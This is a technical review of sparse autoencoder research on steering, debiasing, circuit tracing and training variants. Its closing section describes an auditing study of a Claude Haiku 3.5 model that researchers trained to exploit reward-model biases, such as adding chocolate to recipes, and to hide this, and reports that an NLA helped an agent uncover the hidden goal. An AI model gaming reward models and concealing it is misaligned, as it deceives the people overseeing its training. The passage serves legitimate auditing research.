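The corrected F1 penalises false alarms much more heavily than misses. For a tag on 1% of posts, with the settings used, one false alarm counts as much as about ten misses. This suits steering, where a latent should represent little besides the concept but doesn't need to detect every case of it.

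Jørgensen and Hansen tested the chosen latents on Gemma-2-9B with AxBench's judge, tuning the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored around 0.6. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used to develop it. Randomly chosen latents with their automatic labels scored about as poorly as they had in AxBench.

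Easier concepts explain part of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But when the judge considered only whether the concept was present, latents nearly caught up with prompting, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. The choice of latents also mattered, since those the method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their automatic labels.

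The output score added only a little, so choosing latents that detect a tag well was enough to find many that could also steer. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detectors didn't steer better. The results may differ because AxBench looked for the best latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches on each forum.

The main tests used very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, but SAEs with a higher L0 steered about as well. The relatively high L0 of AxBench's SAEs therefore probably doesn't explain their low scores.

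Together, the two studies suggest that much of the SAEs' deficit in AxBench came from how researchers chose and labelled latents, not from a lack of useful directions in the dictionary. But fixing this took thousands of posts that people had already labelled, and the main advantage of latents over supervised methods was supposed to be that they don't need labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't train difference-in-means or ReFT-r1 on the same labels, so their results don't show that latents are the best use of them. There may also still be no good latent for steering towards concepts outside the 50 best matches.

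Prompting still beat the latents overall, and AxBench's LoReFT also scored higher, at about 0.77 on the same model. The LoRA baseline was fairly weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.64 in AxBench.

The rebuttal has two other limits. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method, and they found that the judge made mistakes. Once, amplifying a latent for Spain made Gemma write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge scored the output 0 on whether it included the concept. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling a model in production.

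### Interpretability and steering

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better, as they might if good labels help people choose latents. It compared 90 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, all with the same width, across five designs and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. It scored each SAE's interpretability by how well automatic labels predicted when its latents fired, and its steering by using AxBench on 100 latents.

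The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or slightly negative among those with an L0 of 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues found that an SAE's interpretability better predicts how well it steers when L0 is low. This is different from finding that SAEs with a low L0 steer better, so it doesn't contradict Jørgensen and Hansen's result on L0.

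Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. The average steering score more than doubled on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, where the output score reached 0.233. Some of this gain may be luck, since they tested several groups of latents from each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

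After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So an interpretability score can help a little when choosing an SAE for steering, but it doesn't help predict how well the SAE's strongest latents will steer.

### Latents against mean differences

Steering with latents can beat difference-in-means on some tasks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) looked for latents that were among the most active at the end of a maths question when the prompt included eight worked examples, but not without them. Xie then steered with just one of these latents, on prompts without the examples, and compared this with steering with the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

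Constant steering made the model repeat "Since Since Since", so Xie used a strength that started high and fell quickly. These are the percentages of answers that contained the correct number, on two sets of maths problems:

| | GSM8K, 2B | SVAMP, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 39.7 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Mean difference | 13.0 | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| One latent | 18.9 | 43.5 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
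| One added word | 18.4 | 44.2 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 48.5 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

The latent beat the mean difference in three of these four cases, and on both models in two further sets of problems. But adding a word to the prompt ("Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one) did about as well as the latent, and worked examples did better than either. The steering was strongest on the first few tokens, so it may have done little more than choose an opening word that leads to step-by-step reasoning.

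For formatting, the latent was better than the mean difference at making Gemma write in capitals (82% against 66%), but the mean difference was slightly better for lower case and far better for JSON, a data format (98% against 44%). Labels were again a poor guide to what latents did. The latent that produced capitals had a label about rules in user agreements, while one with a label about JSON never produced valid JSON.

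Steering with one latent can also waste information if the SAE has split a concept across several. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with many latents at once, choosing those that responded most differently to examples with and without the desired behaviour. They found that some low-ranked latents pointed in much the same direction as the best ones and could be just as useful. When they replaced half of the top 100 latents with others picked at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

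Liu and colleagues therefore add the closest neighbours of the highest-ranked latents, weighting them by similarity. Most of the gains from this step were under 2 percentage points. Even without it, groups of latents did much better than dense directions on Llama-2-7B. In a test of changing a text's sentiment, the best group succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 45% for difference-in-means and 48% for a probe. On Gemma-2-2B the gap was smaller, and difference-in-means did slightly better on one of the three tasks. All of these methods used labelled examples, so the advantage came from combining labels with the SAE's dictionary.

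## How researchers correct the output by hand

The best steering results with latents came from researchers who used labels to choose or combine them. Other practical work with SAEs often needs similar correction, because a single latent seldom matches the concept someone wants. The full process has five steps:

1. Find candidate latents by their labels, by how differently they fire on examples with and without the concept, or by their effect on the model's output.
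2. Test each candidate on cases where it should fire and on similar cases where it should not.
3. Merge latents that each cover part of the concept.
4. Discard latents that have nothing to do with it.
5. Intervene on the remaining latents and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to detect words that start with S and has 200 labelled tokens, 100 of which start with S. (All numbers here are invented.) The best latent fires on 75 of those 100 tokens and on 5 of the others. Its precision is 75 ÷ 80, or 0.94, and its recall is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75.

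The researcher reads the 25 missed tokens and finds that 15 of them are occurrences of "short", "seven" and "silver". Each of these words has its own latent, just as latent 1085 fired on "short" in place of latent 6510. The researcher merges these three latents with latent 6510 into a detector that fires whenever any of the four does. If the three added latents cause no new false alarms, the detector catches 90 S-words and still fires on 5 other tokens. Precision is then 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95, and recall is 0.90.

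This overstates the improvement, because the researcher measured it on the same tokens used to find the gaps. In a fresh sample, the main latent might again miss 25 S-words, but "short", "seven" and "silver" might account for only 4 of them. Recall would then be 0.79. To measure the improvement fairly, the researcher needs tokens that weren't used to choose the latents.

The correction also used 200 labels, which could have trained a dense probe instead. In the real first-letter experiments, no SAE matched the probes. Someone who only wants a detector therefore has little reason to repair the latents. The repair is more useful to someone who wants to know how the SAE divided the concept or to edit the pieces separately.

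### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Since a good detector may have no influence on what the model does, researchers test for influence with three kinds of intervention:

- Necessity: removing the latents should remove the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: keeping only these latents should preserve the behaviour.
- Specificity: changing the latents should leave other behaviour alone.

In the invented example, ablating all four latents should stop the model from naming the S in "short". Ablating only the main latent would not, because it never fired on that word. To test specificity, the researcher could check whether the model still names the T in "table" and still knows what "short" means. The model would probably fail the second check, since the latent for "short" represents the word's meaning as well as its first letter. Chanin and colleagues addressed this by isolating the part of the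 latent's direction that lay along the S probe.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) defines scores for necessity and sufficiency. Marks, Rager and colleagues treat latents and reconstruction errors as nodes in the model's computation and look for a circuit, a small set of nodes that explains a behaviour. To find candidate nodes for subject-verb agreement, they compare prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure, m, is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". A latent's effect is the change in m when the model reads the first prompt with that latent set to its value from the second.

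Measuring this separately for every latent would take too long, so they estimate it:

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (new value − old value)

If the slope is 0.3 and the latent's value falls from 2 to 0, the estimated effect is −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every latent at once. The estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers used a slower version that combines slopes from ten points between the old and new values.

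They score sufficiency with a ratio called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

To get m(circuit), researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average value. To get m(nothing), they set all nodes to their averages. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.75. To test necessity, they compute the same ratio for everything except the circuit, which should be near 0.

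In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance at subject-verb agreement, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret, and removing those errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The circuit that people labelled was also far from complete. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues studied a circuit of 86 nodes to keep the number manageable. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

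Ablation is also hard to interpret because a model can fail for many reasons when someone damages its activations. In the notes to the song *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts (2026) points out that setting a component to zero or to an average doesn't really remove it, but only replaces its value with another one. Potts also describes a more demanding test. Suppose a model correctly computes 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and a researcher thinks that one internal representation holds the sum in brackets. The researcher replaces it with the value it takes when the model computes 3 × (2 + 1). If the hypothesis is correct, the model should now answer 6, a result that damage alone is unlikely to produce.

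### Supernodes in circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit-tracing research relies heavily on merging latents by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It reconstructs the outputs of the model's MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, from a sparse set of latents. For a single prompt, the researchers draw a graph whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in nine case studies, including one on how the model plans rhymes.

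Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the arrows, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary.

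The researchers then label the latents, usually by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and merge related latents into "supernodes". In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merge them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three latents connect to the same later nodes.

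The right grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim the researchers want to illustrate. Sometimes they group latents that fire in similar contexts, and sometimes latents with similar effects or connections. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They call the grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective". In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they included a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, because it shared something relevant with the rest of its group.

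Researchers group related latents into supernodes by hand, partly because a transcoder can split one concept across several latents. In one test, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might need less merging, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

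Ameisen and colleagues say that merging by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises, since another prompt may activate different members of the same category.

Labelling can go wrong even when the task is simple. For addition, the researchers could check each latent against every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given after reading ordinary text. One latent detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it as detecting sums ending in 5 because of what came next in the text. They expect such errors to be worse for fuzzier concepts, such as dozens of shades of refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

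### How well interventions confirm the graphs

To test a graph, researchers change a supernode and check whether the later nodes and the output respond as the graph predicts. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the latents for a final 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as one would expect if the model now added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the 90 from the other paths. By that reasoning, reversing the latents for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the separate paths but not this exact account of the arithmetic.

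Most of the tests are coarser than this. The researchers usually change several latents at once and check only whether the effects go in the right direction. They try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often changes the output too little, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values instead.

The experiment's setup almost guarantees the immediate effect of one latent on the next, so only the later steps in a chain really test the graph. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly latents influence one another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs are informative, but their predictions were much worse many layers after the intervention.

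Some of the computation is missing from the graph, and better grouping can't recover it. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. In another prompt, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling the spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so the researchers had few latents there to merge.

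### Discarding latents with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method whose main step is discarding latents. It is meant for classifiers that have learned a spurious correlation, such as one between gender and profession. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

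The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents behind the classifier's predictions. For each latent, they read the text that activated it most and looked at which tokens it promoted. They ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, such as those that promoted words associated with women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data with these latents still ablated.

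The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the answer no longer depends on gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
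| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using the balanced set | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT did better than the main competing method, concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text only by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of chosen concepts. Choosing latents by human judgement also worked as well as choosing them with the balanced set's labels, and better for the worst group. The researchers tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they couldn't interpret the neurons.

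They later repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, where ablating 43 of 46 latents removed nearly all dependence on gender but damaged the classifier. Accuracy for the worst group was 50.0% until retraining raised it to 92.9%. Ablating random latents had almost no effect on either model, so the choice of latents mattered.

SHIFT's main attraction is that it needs no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. In the discussion *Hard DBIC*, a commenter questioned whether it really works without such information. People interpreted the latents by reading a large, general collection of text, which presumably contains many examples of people whose gender is unusual for their profession. One of SHIFT's developers replied that reading only the biased biographies would probably have worked about as well, but the original experiment didn't test this.

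### Deleting the words instead

A more damaging criticism is that the task was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that most of the improvement came from 10 of the 55 latents. These 10 belong to an SAE placed right after the model turns tokens into vectors, before any further processing, so they can only reflect individual words. Ablating only these 10 gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

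The post then tests a method that needs no SAE: deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a probe. With activations from layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from layer 4, which the original experiment used, it reached only 86.5%. SHIFT with retraining therefore did better at layer 4, but someone deleting words has no reason to use that layer.

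Marks said that this result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he still defended the idea behind it. He was impressed that SHIFT could remove the gender bias, once known, without labels that isolate gender, not that it could discover the bias. Concept bottlenecks were the only other technique he knew of that could remove the bias without such labels.

Deleting words doesn't need those labels either, but it works only when a short list of words carries the unwanted signal. It would not help with a classifier that rewards flattery, for example, because flattery has no fixed vocabulary. SHIFT might help there, but the professor and nurse experiment is weak evidence that it would. Marks himself worried that SHIFT had succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails. *SHIFT relies on token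 level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* suggests trying SHIFT on deception probes and on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may favor answers for agreeing with the user rather than for being right.

### Using latents to find flaws in a dataset

Researchers can also use latents to find data that needs correcting. Before Smith and colleagues trained their final probes for harmful requests, they listed the latents whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to detect question marks. The team then found in the data that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by learning to detect questions.

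As with other discoveries, flaws in the latent matter little here, because the researchers can count the question marks themselves. The SAE can also come from a different model than the one they plan to monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest using a smaller model that already has SAEs to check data for a larger one, since the aim is to learn about the data.

The researchers doubted that linear probes alone would have led them to notice the problem, but thought that Kantamneni and colleagues' approach of running a probe over ordinary text would probably have worked too. The latents saved some effort, but the discovery did not require an SAE.

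### Handing the work to language models

Researchers have automated parts of this work. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person in SHIFT with an algorithm and uses the result to score SAEs:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human version of SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. SAEBench adapted the same idea into its test of spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues report that people and a language model both judged the automatically selected latents to be relevant. However, this selection uses a probe for the unwanted concept, so it requires the labels that SHIFT was meant to avoid.

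Some automated methods leave the final choice of latents to a person. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trains a sparse linear classifier on the latents to find candidates. This takes much less computing time than SHIFT and produces fewer latents to inspect, but people still decide which of them relate to gender.

Language models can now also build supernodes. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, presented at ICML in 2026, gives a language model descriptions of the latents in a graph and asks it to group them. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. In 97 of 100 prompts that require an intermediate step to work out a capital city, the method found a supernode for that step. The researchers then had the model annotate graphs for 200 Wikipedia prompts, and a second model flagged the graphs that deserved a person's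 attention.

This could save a lot of time, but the result of 97 out of 100 comes from prompts where the researchers already knew which intermediate step to look for. A group can also be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it. An automated system could in principle test its groups by intervening on them. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a software library for models with up to 14 billion parameters, combines finding, annotating and intervening on circuits.

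*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* relies less on descriptions. It tests latents on several prompts that mention the same concept in different contexts, then groups latents that respond similarly. The only manual step is approving the list of concepts. Testing on varied prompts should catch some misleading labels, but the project had not yet run its planned steering and ablation experiments. Having a person or model pick the concepts in advance also limits what the method can discover.

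### The risk of confirming a guess

Correcting the output by hand takes researchers' time, and the method already requires a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They also say that each graph takes considerable time and effort to understand.

The more serious problem is that researchers may find what they expected to find. Potts argues that supervision enters supposedly unsupervised research unannounced. When an SAE doesn't show what researchers expect, they adjust the setup and try again, which gradually pushes the results towards the expected answer. Choosing the SAE's training data has a similar effect, and Potts cites as an example the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on prompts from their own task.

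Merging and discarding latents give researchers many more chances to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a researcher tries adding 20 irrelevant latents to a group, one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help by luck. The chance that at least one appears to help is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher reports only the final group, readers can't tell that it may include latents that only appeared to help.

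Interventions reduce this risk but don't remove it, because researchers also choose which latents and layers to intervene on and how strongly. Potts raises the same concern about causal methods that search for a concept's direction. Large networks can represent so much that a powerful enough search will find a direction matching almost any target, even in a random network. Potts's group therefore compares its results with those from random networks and tests whether the structure it finds generalises to new cases, since structure found in random networks doesn't. Both checks would also work for a group of latents chosen by hand.

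The first-letter example shows why researchers should also decide what counts as an instance of the concept before they look at the latents. Someone who finds a latent that misses "short" could add the latent for "short", or decide that the concept was really "common words starting with S" and nothing is missing. Both changes improve the score, but the second does so by redefining the concept to fit the SAE.

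Manual correction is a serious problem for the claim that an SAE reveals the model's own concepts without human input, but not everyone who uses SAEs makes that claim, and correcting the output can be legitimate without it. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, one participant welcomed the circuit-tracing papers partly because they no longer present the output as a "true basis" and allow that people may have to adjust it. Marks was also content to use SAEs as an approximate tool.

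Researchers using an approximate tool still have to make predictions that can fail, and report the failures. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. Ameisen and colleagues' account of addition is falsifiable. Although they chose the supernodes by hand, they reported that the model answered 91 where their explanation implied 92.

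## Changes to training and alternatives to the method

Instead of correcting latents by hand, researchers can change how they train the SAE. Each change also tests an explanation of why SAEs fail. For example, if the sparsity penalty causes absorption, then a loss that penalizes the parent's latent for not activating should reduce absorption. It does, but fixing one failure often makes another worse.

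### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several SAEs of increasing width, nested like Russian dolls. The first 128 latents might form the narrowest, the first 512 the next, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each level has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, the loss adds up the following over all levels:

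‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ

TopK and BatchTopK versions leave out the penalty.

An example using the parent direction p and child direction c from the toy models shows why this reduces absorption. The SAE has two latents, and its inner level contains only the first latent. When both features fire, the activation is p + c.

- If each latent represents one feature, the inner level returns p, with an error of 1 and a penalty of λ. The full SAE has no error and a penalty of 2λ. The total is 1 + 3λ.
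- If the second latent has absorbed the parent, the first stays silent. The inner level returns nothing, so its error is 2. The full SAE has no error and a penalty of 1.41λ. The total is 2 + 1.41λ.

The clean solution has the lower loss for any λ below about 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, the total loss would be 2λ for the clean solution and 1.41λ for absorption, so absorption would have the lower loss for every λ.

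However, the inner level in this example is an SAE with one latent for two features, which produces hedging because its error falls if the first latent includes a little of the child feature. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. In a toy model where only the inner level's loss could train the first latent, that latent's encoder picked up some of every child feature.

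The evidence for this trade-off in language models is less direct. Ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B hedged much more at widths of 4,096 and below, and the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are often that narrow.

### Balancing the two errors

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel out by giving the loss at each level its own weight. Setting the inner levels' weights to 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

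They first tried this on a toy model with one parent and three children. The parent fired on 25% of activations, and each child fired on 15% of those. The SAE had absorption when the inner level had no weight and hedging when it had far too much. A weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE.

The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used five levels with widths from 128 to 32,768 and gave each level a fixed fraction of the next wider level's weight. With a fraction of 0.75, the narrowest level has a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The experiments included ten SAEs for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75 gave less splitting than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE and better results on k-sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), while absorption stayed low.

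Spurious correlation removal (SCR) favoured higher fractions, although it should measure much the same thing as TPP. Chanin and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. Since Chanin's later audit found both tests unreliable, the probing result is better evidence that balancing helps.

This supports the explanation from the toy models, because weakening the inner levels shifts the errors in the predicted direction. But families of features differ in how often their members fire, so one weight can't always balance all of them. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they haven't tested this.

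### Penalising redundant latents

Absorption and splitting may also occur because the usual sparsity rules treat each activation separately, so they don't encourage an SAE to use the same latent for the same concept every time. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding a penalty computed over a whole batch of activations.

If a concept appears in two activations with strengths 3 and 4, the L1 penalty is 7 whether one latent covers both or each has its own latent. C2R instead takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values across the batch, then adds the results for all latents. This penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for one latent and 3 + 4 = 7 for two, so it discourages splitting the concept.

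It can also reverse the incentive for absorption. Suppose a parent fires alone in four activations and with its child in a fifth, always with strength 1:

| | L1 penalty | C2R penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 6 | √5 + 1 = 3.24 |
| Full absorption | 5.41 | √4 + √2 = 3.41 |

These sums don't rule out partial absorption. In this example, the C2R sum is lowest, at 3.16, when the child's latent has taken over a third of the parent's contribution. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 cases of absorption in trained SAEs and found that further absorption would increase the sum in 88.1% of them. The exceptions had little absorption.

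Penalising every pair of latents this way would merge unrelated concepts. C2R therefore compares each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and multiplies the penalty by the square of their cosine similarity. Latents with decoder directions at right angles receive no penalty, which also helps against partial absorption.

Jin and colleagues compared C2R with three other designs on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 100. One of the three designs, OrtSAE, directly penalises similar decoder directions. "Predictions preserved" measures how little the language model's output changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 meaning no change. The scores for absorption and "predictions preserved" are averages over five random seeds.

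| | Absorption | Predictions preserved | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

C2R cut absorption by about two-thirds without making the reconstructions worse. Splitting also fell slightly, from 1.10 latents per letter to 1.04, and scores for automatic labels and causal editing barely changed. But the confidence intervals for absorption in C2R and OrtSAE overlap. The Matryoshka SAE did better than both on absorption, SCR and TPP, though its reconstructions were worse, but only by 0.002 to 0.003.

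Jin and colleagues didn't measure hedging, so C2R may or may not avoid the hedging problem that Matryoshka SAEs have. They warn that C2R could suppress distinct features that have similar directions. Its benefit also depends on the language model. C2R reduced absorption from 0.147 to 0.041 on Llama-3-8B, but absorption on Qwen3-8B was below 0.01 even without it.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

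*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in a tree. A child latent can fire only if its parent fires, and each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, has to reconstruct the activation. During training, the method regularly moves dead children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

Under Dorrell's theory, if "labrador" is a child of "dog" in the concept tree, an SAE with an L1 penalty wouldn't learn a "dog" latent that fails to fire on labradors. The latent could still fire too weakly, though, or miss cases that latents elsewhere in the tree pick up instead.

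Cao and colleagues also show that it is easy to mistake unrelated latents for parent and child. In a common test, one latent counts as the parent of another if it is nearly always active when the other fires. By this test, a latent that fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning was the parent of many others. A latent that fired on words about time also counted as the parent of one that fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words too.

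They therefore train a linear probe to detect the child's concept and also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five most similar to the probe's.

They compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs had far more pairs that met both requirements than the other designs. They had less absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE and about as much as a Matryoshka SAE, and they reconstructed activations better than either. But their latents overlapped slightly more than those of Matryoshka SAEs, and many more were dead. The main experiments examine the dictionary itself and don't include a detection or steering task.

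### Reusing a core of latents

The next repair is aimed at instability between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly select the most useful latents and carry them over to a new SAE:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. Score each latent in the narrowest level by multiplying its value by the slope of the language model's loss along its decoder direction, and ignoring the sign. For example, a value of 2 and a slope of −0.3 give 0.6.
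3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy their encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around these core latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and causal editing, but their label scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0. The main comparison didn't count the core latents towards the limit on active latents, but the trends were similar when they were counted.

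A control experiment suggests that the selected directions were useful. When Martin-Linares and Ling froze 197 random encoder directions instead, training drove those latents' activity towards zero, whereas the selected latents had stayed active.

Persistence across rounds is weaker evidence that a latent is reproducible than being found again in a fresh training run, because each round copies the core from the last. The latent's threshold and decoder direction can also change between rounds, so it may not do the same thing in each.

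The selection also favours common concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling combine a latent's scores across tokens by taking a high percentile, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, even the stable latents fired on only 0.44% of tokens on average. So the method may produce a consistent set of very general latents, but it is unlikely to help with rare concepts.

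### Describing activations in words

All these repairs keep a fixed list of directions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the activation from this description alone.

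Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the activations' variance. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning to recover activations from those descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

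The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The final NLAs showed little sign of relying on a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

#### Auditing with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

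An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without searching the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents found none for reward-model bias in general, which is another omission that matters in practice.

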